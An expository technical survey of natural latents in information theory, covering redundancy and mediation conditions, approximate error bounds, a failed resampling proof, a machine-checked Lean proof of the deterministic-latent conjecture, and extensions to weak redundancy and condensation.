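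Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. The rolls are independent given the bias, but a single roll reveals little about it, so the bias is not a redund over single rolls. Any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, which is a weaker form of redundancy, but the proven error bound for that form grows with the number of observed variables. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as X1 and the last 500 as X2. Each half then contains enough data to estimate the bias, and the bound has only two redundancy terms. However, rolls in the same half no longer have to be independent given the latent.

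With only two coin flips, grouping cannot help. In an earlier post, Wentworth and Lorell give this as a case with no good natural latent, because two flips are too few to estimate the bias accurately. Under a uniform prior on the bias, the two flips agree two thirds of the time and have 0.082 bits of mutual information. A constant latent therefore has a total error of only 0.082 bits, even though it explains none of the dependence. An error in bits means little unless it is compared with the information the parts share.

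### The two kinds of common information

An exact redund is a common function in Gács and Körner's sense, and the largest one is the component label J. An exact mediator is a variable that satisfies Wyner's constraint. An exact natural latent exists when one variable is both an exact redund and an exact mediator, and J is then that variable. This happens exactly when the Gács-Körner value, the mutual information and Wyner's measure are equal, by Ahlswede and Körner's argument. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains this correspondence in detail.

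The conditions for a natural latent are older than the name. In 2015, *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* described a common function Q as perfectly resolving two variables if I(X1;X2|Q), H(Q|X1) and H(Q|X2) are all zero. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, had already studied how well a single variable can resolve the dependence between two others when it cannot do so perfectly. For a cryptographic application, they used the answer to bound what two parties can jointly generate without revealing too much to each other. Wentworth and Lorell connected the conditions to other people's models through the theorem that every mediator determines every redund.

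That theorem applies even when no natural latent exists. J is a function of every exact mediator, so Alice can always translate J into Bob's model, but J is constant for most distributions.

The stochastic redundancy errors also have a counterpart in the Gray-Wyner network. If L is the common message, I(L;X2|X1) is the waste at the receiver that wants only X1, and I(L;X1|X2) is the waste at the other. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives an identity that holds for any latent and any distribution:

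I(L;X2|X1) + I(L;X1|X2) = I(L;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|L).

So the redundancy errors add up to the information L carries beyond the mutual information, plus the dependence that remains after conditioning on L. If L is a mediator, no dependence remains, and the identity reduces to the one used to show that Wyner's measure is at least as large as the mutual information.

### The bottleneck at β = 2

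Suppose L depends on X1 alone, perhaps with noise, as in the Information Bottleneck. The three stochastic errors then simplify:

- I(L;X2|X1) = 0, because X2 adds nothing about L for someone who knows X1.
- I(L;X1|X2) = I(L;X1) − I(L;X2). The pair carries I(L;X1) bits about L, and X2 alone supplies I(L;X2) of them.
- I(X1;X2|L) = I(X1;X2) − I(L;X2). L and X1 together carry I(X1;X2) bits about X2, and L alone supplies I(L;X2) of them.

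Their sum is

I(L;X1) − 2 I(L;X2) + I(X1;X2).

The last term does not depend on L, so minimising the total error is the same as solving the bottleneck with β = 2. β is 2 because each bit that L supplies about X2 lowers both the mediation error and the redundancy error. The redundancy error falls because someone who sees X2 can recover more of L.

For the noisy copy with p = 0.1, the errors are as follows.

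| Latent L | I(X1;X2∣L) | I(L;X1∣X2) | I(L;X2∣X1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| X1 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| X1 flipped with probability 0.054 | 0.124 | 0.289 | 0 | 0.413 |
| Wyner's mediator | 0 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.342 |

The third row is the bottleneck's solution at β = 2, which has the smallest total of any latent made from X1 alone. Wyner's mediator depends on both variables and has a smaller total, so restricting L to one variable raises the minimum total.

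The link gives a principled reason to choose β = 2, which the bottleneck alone does not, but only if the three errors have equal weight. Giving the mediation error twice the weight of the other two means minimising I(L;X1) − 3 I(L;X2), so β = 3. The link also doesn't make the search easy, since Bruno and Vaccaro's hardness proof covers β = 2.

### Latents of a fixed size

Daniel C proposes a different objective in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*. It treats all the observed variables alike and uses the deterministic redundancy errors. Suppose L is a function of the observed variables X1 to Xn and has a fixed entropy, H(L) = k. Let Σ be the sum of the n mutual informations I(Xi;L). Then

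- the redundancy errors add up to nk − Σ
- the mediation error is TC + k − Σ, where TC is the total correlation of X1 to Xn.

The first formula holds because H(L|Xi) = k − I(Xi;L). The second follows from the total correlation that remains given L, which is TC + I(L;X1,…,Xn) − Σ. Here I(L;X1,…,Xn) equals k because L is a function of the observed variables.

Among latents of the same entropy, raising Σ therefore lowers both kinds of error by the same amount, so lowering one never raises the other. The shared bit, where TC is 1, shows this for three latents with 1 bit of entropy each.

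| Latent | Σ | Sum of redundancy errors | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A XOR B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The conflict returns when k changes. A constant has no redundancy error but explains none of the dependence between the parts, while a latent with more entropy can explain more of it but is harder to recover from one part. A follow-up post, *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, identifies where the conflict is unavoidable. The entropy of L can increase to that of the largest redund without any redundancy error, and it can decrease to that of the smallest mediator without any mediation error. A natural latent exists when these two entropies are equal.

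The result is useful when searching for latents, because n separate mutual informations are probably easier to estimate than the dependence that remains among all the variables. But if L contains noise of its own, I(L;X1,…,Xn) is less than k and can differ between latents of the same entropy, so the latent with the largest Σ may not have the smallest mediation error.

### The absence of PID

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems do not use partial information decomposition (PID). Their redundancy condition concerns whether each part determines L, not how much information the parts give about a target, and the theorems have no target. For example, the inputs of an AND gate have PID redundancy about its output under BROJA, but their only redund is a constant.

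One can still apply PID afterwards, with L as the target and X1 and X2 as the sources. The stochastic redundancy error I(L;X1|X2) then equals the unique information of X1 plus the synergy, and the other error, I(L;X2|X1), equals the unique information of X2 plus the synergy. If both errors are zero and no atom is negative, all the information X1 and X2 carry about L is PID redundancy.

Daniel C uses this decomposition to show that when both errors are at most ε, X1 alone supplies all but at most 2ε of the information the pair supplies about L. PID is helpful for describing this, but the chain rule gives a tighter bound without it, because the shortfall is exactly I(L;X2|X1), which is at most ε.

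### Testing the assumptions

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in the assumption that Alice and Bob agree about the observed variables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample. X1 is a string of a million random bits sent into a channel, and X2 is the string that comes out. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input perfectly, but assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output being unrelated noise. Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, but assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to a perfect copy.

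For Alice, X1 is a natural latent with a total error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent with an equally small error. The KL divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction, yet Alice's latent carries a million bits about the data and Bob's carries none. Longer strings make this gap larger relative to the divergence, so the hoped-for kind of bound cannot hold.

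How much this matters depends on whether 50 bits counts as close. It is tiny next to a million, but it means odds of about a quadrillion to one, and seeing the input and output once would show which agent was right. Several commenters thought that agents who disagree this much about a channel should have different concepts of it. That is a fair reply to this example, but it doesn't settle how close two realistic models must be for their latents to match.

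The post considers several repairs, including a different measure of closeness and a theory built on a single true distribution. It also considers using a particular latent, made by redrawing X1 from its distribution given X2 and X2 from its distribution given X1. In the example, Alice's and Bob's versions of this latent still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal. But given any value of the latent, the two forecasts of the data differ by about 100 bits on average. The post proves a general bound for this construction, but the bound gets weaker as the number of variables grows.

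The agreed split into parts matters just as much. In the shared-bit example, the parts are (S,A) and (S,B). If the same four bits are regrouped so that one part contains both copies of S and the other contains A and B, the two parts are independent, and the natural latent is a constant instead of S. One reply in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post is that sensors occupy particular places, so locality in space and time already supplies most of the split. This works well for a gas, but it helps less with the vitality of a city or the meaning of a text, where people could reasonably divide the evidence in several ways.

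Bob's latent also has to explain all the dependence between the parts. If it leaves 2 bits unexplained, the theorem allows up to 2 bits of Alice's latent to be missing from it, even if hers is exactly natural.

Finally, Alice may have no exact natural latent to translate. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) reports that in any jointly Gaussian system without perfect correlations, a latent that satisfies the redundancy conditions exactly is independent of the whole system. With three or more parts, a common function may not be a natural latent. In the triadic distribution, all three variables contain S, but given S, the remaining three bits are still linked by XOR. The distribution therefore has no exact natural latent, although S is a shared concept that every mediator determines.

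## Approximate natural latents and their error bounds

Noisy data usually have no exact natural latent with any content, so the theory has to allow approximate ones. It therefore matters how small the errors can be, and whether two agents who each accept small errors still end up with the same concept.

### Noise in the latent

One part of the data can fail to determine a latent for two reasons. The other part may hold information about the latent that this part lacks, or the latent may contain noise that neither part reveals. The chain rule separates these:

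H(L|X1) = I(L;X2|X1) + H(L|X1,X2).

The left-hand side is the deterministic redundancy error, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced in 2024. The stochastic error, I(L;X2|X1), leaves out the noise, so it is never larger than the deterministic error.

The coin of unknown bias from the last section shows how far apart the two can be. X1 and X2 are batches of 1,000 flips each, and their mutual information is about 3.9 bits.

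| Latent | I(X1;X2∣L) | Each stochastic redundancy error | Each deterministic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | 0 | 0.50 | infinite |
| Bias rounded down to a tenth | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Constant | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |

The exact bias has an infinite deterministic error because no batch of flips determines a real number to every decimal place. Its stochastic error is only half a bit, because a second batch doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* points out that this error doesn't vanish, however long the batches are. Longer batches only make it small relative to the information the batches share, which grows by about half a bit each time the number of flips doubles.

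Someone who sees one batch can name the right tenth about 90 per cent of the time. In general, the best guess of L from X1 is wrong with probability at most H(L|X1)/2, where H is measured in bits.

The difference between the two kinds of error matters for translation between agents. Suppose Alice's latent is the shared bit S together with a private coin flip. This is an exact stochastic natural latent, because the flip is independent of the data. But no latent of Bob's determines her flip, so the theorem that every mediator determines every redund fails for stochastic latents. Wentworth and Lorell were unhappy with their earlier paper on stochastic latents because every result needed an awkward caveat. They wanted to work with deterministic latents without losing generality.

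### How small the errors can get

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* also gives the best possible trade-off for two Gaussian variables with positive correlation ρ, using a result of Sula and Gastpar. If s is the correlation that remains between the variables once L is known, the mediation error is −½ log₂(1 − s²). The larger of the two stochastic redundancy errors is then at least

½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + s)].

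For ρ = 0.8, the variables share 0.737 bits. A latent that explains all of this has a redundancy error of at least 0.424 bits for at least one of the variables. Leaving 0.05 bits unexplained lowers that minimum to 0.258 bits, so insisting on perfect mediation makes little sense.

The smallest bound that all three errors can meet is 0.159 bits. This bound rises as the variables become more alike, to about 0.208 bits as ρ approaches 1, and then drops to zero when they are identical. Better sensors therefore don't push the errors towards zero, but the shared information grows without limit, so the bound becomes a smaller fraction of it. That fraction is 22 per cent at ρ = 0.8 and 7 per cent at ρ = 0.99.

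### The conjecture and the proof that failed

Whenever an exact stochastic natural latent exists, so does an exact deterministic one, the component label J of Gács and Körner. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured an approximate version: if a stochastic natural latent has errors of at most ε, there should be a deterministic one with errors of perhaps 2ε or 3ε. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. The proof had to give a bound that holds for large errors as well as small ones and shrinks to zero with ε.

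Four months later they announced a proof of their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. A commenter there supplied a helpful example. The temperature affects whether a mirror fogs and whether someone has goose pimples. Suppose that each sign reveals about as much about the temperature as both together, and that the two are independent given the temperature. Neither sign determines the temperature, but each may nearly determine whether it is low enough for the mirror to fog. The proof was meant to find a variable like that in three steps:

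1. Replace the temperature with a fresh draw from its distribution given the mirror alone. The skin then adds nothing about the new variable for someone who has seen the mirror.
2. Among the latents that are at least as good as this one on every error, pick one for which no error can fall without another rising.
3. Merge any values of that latent that give the same forecast for the mirror. The proof claimed that the mirror then determines the merged latent.

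The first step, resampling, eliminates one redundancy error, and the proof relied on the other errors not growing much as a result. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed that resampling could increase an error by a factor of at most 9, and the error bound for the deterministic latent included that factor.

The argument for the factor of 9 began by blanking out the latent most of the time. This shrinks every error in the same proportion, so it seemed enough to prove the bound for very small errors. For two close distributions p and q, the KL divergence is approximately 2 Σ (√p − √q)², which is a squared straight-line distance. By the triangle inequality, the distance for the new error was at most the sum of three distances, each at most √ε in suitable units. It was therefore at most 3√ε, and its square at most 9ε.

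In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the approximation fails. It requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1 for every outcome, but blanking out the latent shrinks both probabilities without changing their ratio. Suppose one distribution gives an outcome a small probability z and the other gives it z/100. The KL divergence is then about 3.6z nats, while the approximation gives 1.6z. Both go to zero with z, but the KL divergence stays about 2.2 times as large as the approximation.

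Gillen and Harwood also found a counterexample in which resampling raises the error more than tenfold, and later a family of counterexamples in which it raises the error by an arbitrarily large factor. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier found such cases in numerical searches but attributed them to rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood suspected rounding errors in their own counterexample too, until they redid the calculation symbolically.

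An example with a rare event shows what goes wrong. Let X1 be 1 with a tiny probability t and 0 otherwise. When X1 is 1, a coin flip sets X2 to 0 or 1, and when X1 is 0, X2 is 0. If the latent is X2 itself, the only error comes from the coin flip, which X1 does not reveal, so the total error is t bits.

Suppose we now resample the latent from X1. When X1 is 1, the new latent is a fresh coin flip, so it can be 1 even when X2 is 0. Given only X2 = 0, the probability of this is about t/4. Such cases are rare, but their surprise grows without limit as t shrinks. For t = 2⁻⁵⁰, the new redundancy error is about 12.9t, which exceeds 9t. The theorem assumes that every combination of values is possible, but replacing the zeros here with probabilities far smaller than t would barely change the result.

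The failed step does not affect the translation theorems of the last section, which concern latents that already satisfy the deterministic conditions. Their proof uses only the chain rule. Without the failed step, however, Wentworth and Lorell could no longer guarantee that deterministic latents exist whenever stochastic ones do.

### KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence

At the end of October, Lorell proved a version of the resampling theorem with a different measure of error. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

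JS(p,q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m).

Suppose a fair coin decides whether to draw a sample from p or from q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence JS(p,q) is the information that the sample gives about the coin, so it is never more than 1 bit, and a rare but very surprising outcome cannot dominate it. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality exactly, so the proof needs no approximation.

Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the two redundancy errors and ε_m the mediation error, each now a Jensen-Shannon divergence between the true distribution and one that satisfies the condition perfectly. After resampling from X1,

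- the first redundancy error is zero
- the second is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)²
- the mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_m)².

Each new error is at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_m). If the original errors all equal ε, the bounds are 9ε, the same factor as in the failed proof for KL. In the rare-event example, the redundancy error falls from about 0.31t to 0.28t.

This made resampling work but didn't save the conjecture, and it changed what the errors mean. Under KL divergence, the stochastic errors are conditional mutual informations, so the chain rule relates them to the other quantities in the theory. The Jensen-Shannon errors have no such rule, and they can't measure how much information a latent fails to capture because they are capped at 1 bit. One reader of Lorell's proof defended KL's asymmetry because it measures how much is lost by modelling a true distribution with a false one. Another reader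 asked what that means for two agents' beliefs, since neither distribution has to be the true one.

A weaker result holds under KL divergence. If the latent is redrawn from X1 alone and the result is then averaged so that it depends on X2 alone, the new distribution's divergence from the original is at most the sum of the two redundancy errors. In the rare-event example, the divergence is 0.86t and the sum is t. The bound holds because the divergence weights each log-ratio by the original probabilities, under which the latent never takes the value that causes the problem. The resampled latent's own error is weighted by the new probabilities, which give that value a nonzero probability.

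### A copy or a constant

While looking for another proof, Gillen and Harwood noted that two trivial latents already give a bound. The only error of a constant is the unexplained dependence, I(X1;X2). The only error of a copy of X1 is H(X1|X2), and that of a copy of X2 is H(X2|X1). Some deterministic latent therefore always has a total error of at most

min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

For the noisy copy, this total is 0.469 bits, the lowest of any deterministic latent. Wyner's mediator has a stochastic total of 0.342 bits, so allowing noise in the latent lowers the total by at least a quarter. In one family of distributions that Gillen and Harwood searched numerically, the best deterministic latent switched from a copy to a constant as the variables became less correlated. Its total error appeared to be at most twice that of the best stochastic latent throughout the search.

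The bound is much weaker for larger systems. For the two batches of coin flips, it is 3.9 bits, the same as the error of a constant. The bias rounded to the nearest tenth has a deterministic total of only 1.6 bits, and the exact bias has a stochastic total of 1 bit. A proof of the conjecture had to show that every system has something like the rounded bias.

### The machine-checked proof

In August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of an argument by computer. It shows that there is a constant C such that any two variables with finitely many values have a function Γ of the pair (X1,X2) with

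I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|L) + I(L;X2|X1) + I(L;X1|X2)]

for every latent L. The errors are the original ones based on KL divergence, and C is the same for all systems, however large. The conjecture is therefore true, though with a much larger factor than the bounty had asked for.

| Value of C | Source | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,771 | Lorell's original proof | Lean, plus a commenter's independent formal statement |
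| 698 | Later contribution to the code | Lean, plus a clean rebuild by an AI system |
| 96 | Later contribution to the code | None reported beyond the Lean proof |

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. For the first value, a commenter had separately formalized the conjecture, without AI and before the announcement. The commenter derived that version from Lorell's files with a little connecting code and ran a checker designed to resist deliberate cheating. Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the second version for another commenter and found no missing steps or unusual axioms. It also found that the main theorem in the files still gave 1,771.

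The true value of C is probably far lower. Numerical searches by Lorell, and earlier ones by Gillen and Harwood, suggested a value of about 1.84. A contributor has since reported a formal proof that C is at least 1.948. The contributor has also extended the theorem to any number of observed variables, with a bound that depends on their number.

So far the theorem matters more in principle than in practice. For the noisy copy, Wyner's mediator and C = 96 give a bound of 33 bits, whereas a simple copy has an error of 0.469 bits. The bound is better than the error of a constant latent only if the stochastic errors total about 1 per cent or less of the information that X1 and X2 share. A smaller C and a proof that people can follow would both help. Lorell gave no prose version of the proof, and the theorem is a claim that Γ exists, without a practical way to find it.

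If Alice finds a stochastic natural latent with a total error of ε, there is a deterministic latent Γ such that every exact mediator leaves at most Cε bits of uncertainty about Γ. This completes the argument about translation, because Bob's model nearly determines Γ whatever noise Alice's latent contains.

### Why the errors have to be added

One contributor wanted a stronger theorem, in which Γ leaves no more dependence unexplained than L does and only the redundancy error may grow by a constant factor. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, which one can check by hand.

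Let X2 be the noisy copy of X1 with flip probability 0.1. A coin lands heads with probability λ. The latent L equals X1 on heads and is blank on tails. Its errors are

- I(X1;X2|L) = (1 − λ) × 0.531
- I(L;X1|X2) = λ × 0.469
- I(L;X2|X1) = 0.

Γ has to match the first of these. A constant leaves all 0.531 bits unexplained, so it fails for every λ above zero.

Any non-constant function Γ of the pair has redundancy errors that total at least 0.469 bits. To see why, we can arrange the four possible pairs in a circle: (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0). Neighbouring pairs share a value of X1 or of X2. Since Γ isn't constant, it must change at two or more places around the circle. At each change, the shared value alone doesn't determine Γ, which adds 0.469/2 bits to the total. Γ = X1 has a total of exactly 0.469 bits. This is 1/λ times L's redundancy error, a ratio that is 100 for λ = 0.01 and grows without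 limit as λ approaches 0.

L can use X1 one time in a hundred and incur a hundredth of the error, whereas a deterministic function must use it always or never. But the example works only if the cap is exact. If Γ may leave even a small fixed amount more dependence unexplained than L, a constant Γ becomes acceptable once λ is small enough. The original theorem allows this exchange because it adds the errors together.

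### When two agents only nearly agree

All these bounds assume a single joint distribution for the data. Alice and Bob have different distributions for the million-bit channel in the last section, which comes from *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Alice expects a copy and Bob expects noise, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

Alice and Bob are close by KL divergence, which is only about 50 bits. For a channel of N bits and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the KL divergence is about M bits, and the latents' errors are about N/2ᴹ bits. M only has to be somewhat larger than log₂ N for the errors to be small, so the N-bit difference between the latents can be exponentially large compared with the KL divergence. However, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between Alice and Bob is almost 1 bit, the largest value it can take.

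The hoped-for theorem would still fail with Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose Alice is certain that the output is noise, while Bob thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is a perfect copy of the million-bit input. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their distributions is then only about 0.0005 bits. A constant is an exact natural latent for Alice, but it leaves about 1,000 bits of dependence unexplained for Bob, because a perfect copy would share a million bits with the input and he gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The KL divergence, by contrast, is about 1,000 bits when Bob's distribution is taken as the true one.

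In both examples, Alice and Bob could share a concept by choosing a suitable latent. Let J be the input string when the output matches it, and blank otherwise. In the original example, J is a natural latent for both of them, with a total error of about a ten-trillionth of a bit. They agree on what each value of J implies about the data, and differ only in that Alice expects a string and Bob expects a blank. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proves a related general result that if a latent stays natural when the weights of a mixture change, it is also natural for each distribution in the mixture.

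J has a smaller error than a constant even by Bob's own standard, but only by about a billionth of a bit, so no realistic amount of data would lead him to prefer J. A commenter on the original post suggested that real agents would keep the two hypotheses separate in such a case, each with its own latents, instead of deriving one latent from the average. J has this form, since it contains the string under one hypothesis and nothing under the other.

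Every error in the theory is an average over what an agent expects to see, which is a problem for shared concepts. A million bits of disagreement in a case with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ adds almost nothing to the error. Yet if that case occurs, Bob's constant gives no information about a string that Alice's latent describes completely. Two agents with small errors can therefore rely on a translation in situations that both consider ordinary. After a surprise, they can rely on it only if their latents remain natural under their new beliefs, which a small error under the old beliefs does not guarantee.

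## Abstractions that no single part carries

All the results so far require each observed variable on its own to reveal nearly everything about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a picture of a bike cut into small patches. The bike's colour is a redund to the extent that any one patch reveals it. Many ordinary concepts fail this test. For example, nobody can tell from one pixel whether a picture shows a dog.

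A reader of one of Wentworth and Lorell's earlier posts made the same objection about atoms. The state of one atom is equally consistent with a dog, a cat or an elephant. Larger pieces can help, since a stretch of a dog's DNA identifies the species. But in a machine designed down to the last atom, the position of one arm may be consistent with both gathering resources and travelling fast. One could instead compare the same object at different times, because a dog remains a dog in every frame of a video. The reader found this unambitious, since many abstractions seem to concern how the parts combine at a single moment.

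Wentworth agreed that most everyday abstractions don't need to be recoverable from every part. He also thought the weaker condition in his and Lorell's earlier work was too permissive.

### Losing one part

Strong redundancy requires H(L|Xᵢ) to be small for every i. Weak redundancy requires only H(L|X₋ᵢ) to be small for every i, where X₋ᵢ is all the observed variables except Xᵢ. With two variables, the two conditions are the same.

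Weak redundancy suits statistical generalisations. A commenter asked Wentworth and Lorell about average differences between men and women, which nobody can infer from meeting one of each. They replied that the averages in a large sample barely change when one person is removed, which is all the weak condition requires. The strong condition would allow only generalisations that hold for every individual, but it gives much smaller errors.

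Comparing an average with a parity shows what the weak condition excludes. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,001 times, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. The table gives the remaining uncertainty about two latents, in bits.

| Latent | Seeing all flips but one | Seeing one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Which side came up more often | 0.001 | 0.81 |
| Whether the number of heads is odd | 0.72 | 1.00 |

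The missing flip can change the majority only if the other 1,000 flips split evenly, which has a probability of 1 in 1,001. It always matters for the parity. (The parity error is below 1 bit only because the other flips reveal the coin's bias, which helps to guess the missing one.)

A mediator still determines every exact weak redund, but the bound for approximate ones is worse. If W is an exact mediator,

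H(L|W) ≤ Σ H(L|X₋ᵢ), summed over all i.

We can show this by revealing the variables one at a time to someone who knows W. Because the variables are independent given W, each one removes at most as much uncertainty about L as it would if it came last, which is at most H(L|X₋ᵢ). For the majority of the 1,001 flips, the sum is 1,001 × 1/1,001 = 1 bit. This bound is useless because a one-bit variable can never have more than 1 bit of uncertainty, and the true uncertainty given the bias is only about 0.04 bits. The two batches of 1,000 flips in the earlier example gave a bound of 0.058 bits because the sum had only two terms.

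Weak redundancy also admits latents that hardly summarise anything. If the three observed variables are the two inputs of XOR and its output, any two determine the third, so a copy of the whole system is a weak redund. The copy is also a mediator, since nothing remains uncertain once it is known, so the weak natural latent contains everything. The same is true of the dyadic and triadic distributions, neither of which has an exact natural latent in the strong sense.

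A dog remains recognisable after losing many of its atoms. Wentworth would like to prove that if most random samples of 2 per cent of the atoms reveal the dog, the distribution given the latent has some simple form. The obvious version of this theorem is false, because XOR-like codes can spread a message over many variables so that any 2 per cent of them reveal it and any smaller number reveal nothing. Wentworth thought such codes need variables with exponentially large entropy, so a reasonable limit on the variables' size might make the theorem true.

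The limit would have to be very tight. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, can spread a 10-bit message over 1,000 variables of 10 bits each, so that any 20 of them are enough to recover the message but fewer give no information about it. Given the message, the variables still have a total correlation of 9,810 bits, so the message explains almost none of their dependence.

### Synergy within parts, redundancy across them

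In 2025, Thane Ruthenis proposed building a hierarchy of abstractions out of both redundant and synergistic information. The aim is to describe a system using functions of its variables that lose no information and have the smallest possible total entropy.

Without synergy, this means finding what each subset of the variables shares and storing it once. Ruthenis's example is a shop with six products. All six share a factor A that makes them products, and five also share a factor B that makes them toys. Three of the toys are cars (C) and three are construction sets (D), with a Lego car counted as both. Each product also has its own details. "Toy" is the combination of A and B, while B alone is a correction to "product" that may mean nothing by itself. Given A, B and D, C is a natural latent over the three cars.

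Ruthenis then defines the synergistic variable of a set as the variable s that carries the most information about the whole set but none about any smaller part of it. This definition doesn't use a target. For two independent fair bits, s is their XOR.

This definition is too strict for Ruthenis's own example, in which eight adjacent cells of a 100-by-100 grid are on, the rest are off, and s is meant to be the shape they make. Anyone who sees all the cells except one can work out the last cell and therefore the shape, so the shape is a weak redund, which the definition excludes. The definition also excludes any property of a dog that survives the loss of an atom.

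The more promising part of the proposal combines the two kinds of information at different levels. A dog's skull, DNA and bark each reveal that it is a dog, so its species is redundant across them. Each of these features depends on the arrangement of many atoms. Similarly, programs in different languages can compute the same function, even though no single instruction in any of them reveals it. Ruthenis adds that such redundancy may depend on context. A dog's head identifies a dog only if we already know we are looking at an ordinary animal and not, say, a statue.

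Two independent fair bits contain 2 bits of information, but adding their XOR as a third variable raises the sum of the variables' entropies to 3 bits, so the description is no longer the smallest. Ruthenis acknowledges this problem and has no settled solution. PID avoids it by assigning amounts of information to its atoms without defining variables, but Ruthenis wants a constructive version in which each atom is a separate variable.

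A commenter replied that general PID atoms may not exist, citing the impossibility results for three or more sources. The commenter added that BROJA gives only the amount of unique information, not a variable that carries it. Ruthenis expected this to matter little in a world with clean abstractions, because impossibility theorems cover every distribution, including ones without helpful structure. That is reasonable for worst cases in general, but the contradiction comes from the XOR copy, which is a very simple and exact distribution. Ruthenis's argument needs a definition of "clean" that excludes the XOR copy, and Ruthenis does not give one.

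### Choosing which groups must suffice

The same commenter suggested a simpler approach that doesn't measure synergy. It takes a collection of groups of observed variables, which may overlap, and requires each group to determine the latent. In strong redundancy each group is a single variable, and in weak redundancy each group contains all the variables except one. For a dog, the collection could contain every set of atoms large enough to recognise the dog from.

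These collections label the nodes of the redundancy lattice, but here they specify which latents qualify, so there are no atoms that have to add up. A latent that qualifies for one collection also qualifies for every collection above it in the lattice. In the XOR copy, X1 qualifies for {1}{23}, because X2 and X3 together also determine it. The pair (X1,X2) qualifies only higher up, for {12}{13}{23}.

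Translation between agents still works under the mild condition that no observed variable belongs to every group that determines the latent. In the exact case, every mediator then determines the latent. Given the value of Bob's mediator W, the observed variables are independent, so each can change while the others stay fixed. Changing one variable cannot change the latent, because at least one group that determines the latent leaves that variable out. We can therefore change all the variables, one after another, without changing the latent, which means that W alone determines it.

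Approximate latents translate better if the collection contains two groups with no member in common. We can treat these groups as the two parts in the original theorem, so the bound again has only two redundancy terms, however many atoms there are. A latent recoverable from any 2 per cent of the atoms therefore translates far better than we would expect from weak redundancy alone.

Someone still has to choose the collection, unless the situation determines it. A natural example is when several agents see different, partly overlapping sets of variables, and each agent's observations form a group. For the dog, listing the sets of atoms that suffice seems to require knowing what a dog is.

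### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows a latent for every subset of the observed variables, so there is no need to choose a collection. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, illustrates it with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a tag for any of them. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so putting the equations in one notebook with both tags saves the clerk from carrying them twice for anyone who asks about both.

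Formally, there is a latent L_S for each non-empty set S of observed variables, though most of these latents are usually constant. The latents whose sets include i must together determine Xi. A question about a group A requires reading every L_S whose set overlaps A, and its cost is the conditioned score:

score(A) = Σ H(L_S | all L_T with T strictly larger than S and containing it), summed over all S that overlap A.

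The score conditions on those larger sets' latents because a reader who needs L_S always has them too. The score is at least H(X_A), the entropy of the group's variables. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this lower bound for every group.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example in which a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two on that topic. The topic has 1 bit of entropy, and each choice of word adds another bit.

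| Where the topic is stored | One word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, H(X_A) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Separately with each word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| In the latent for words 2 and 3, and again with word 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| In the latent for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the last arrangement is perfect. Questions about single words do not distinguish the arrangements, so the theory depends on people asking about several variables at once. Demski finds this assumption somewhat artificial and hard to justify except by its results. But he notes that dropping it would make the problem trivial, because one could store each answer separately. He also points out that the score does not count the computation needed to get an answer from the latents.

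The excess of the score over its minimum splits exactly into two parts. One is the uncertainty about the latents that remains for someone who sees X_A. The other is the dependence between the latents that the ordering by set inclusion does not explain. A perfect condensation has neither, which gives two conditions:

- Each L_S is a function of every single observed variable in S.
- Given the latents of the larger sets that contain S, L_S is independent of all the other latents except those of subsets of S.

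The first condition makes L_S a redund over the variables in S. Rare errors can therefore destroy an exact condensation, just as they can destroy an exact common function.

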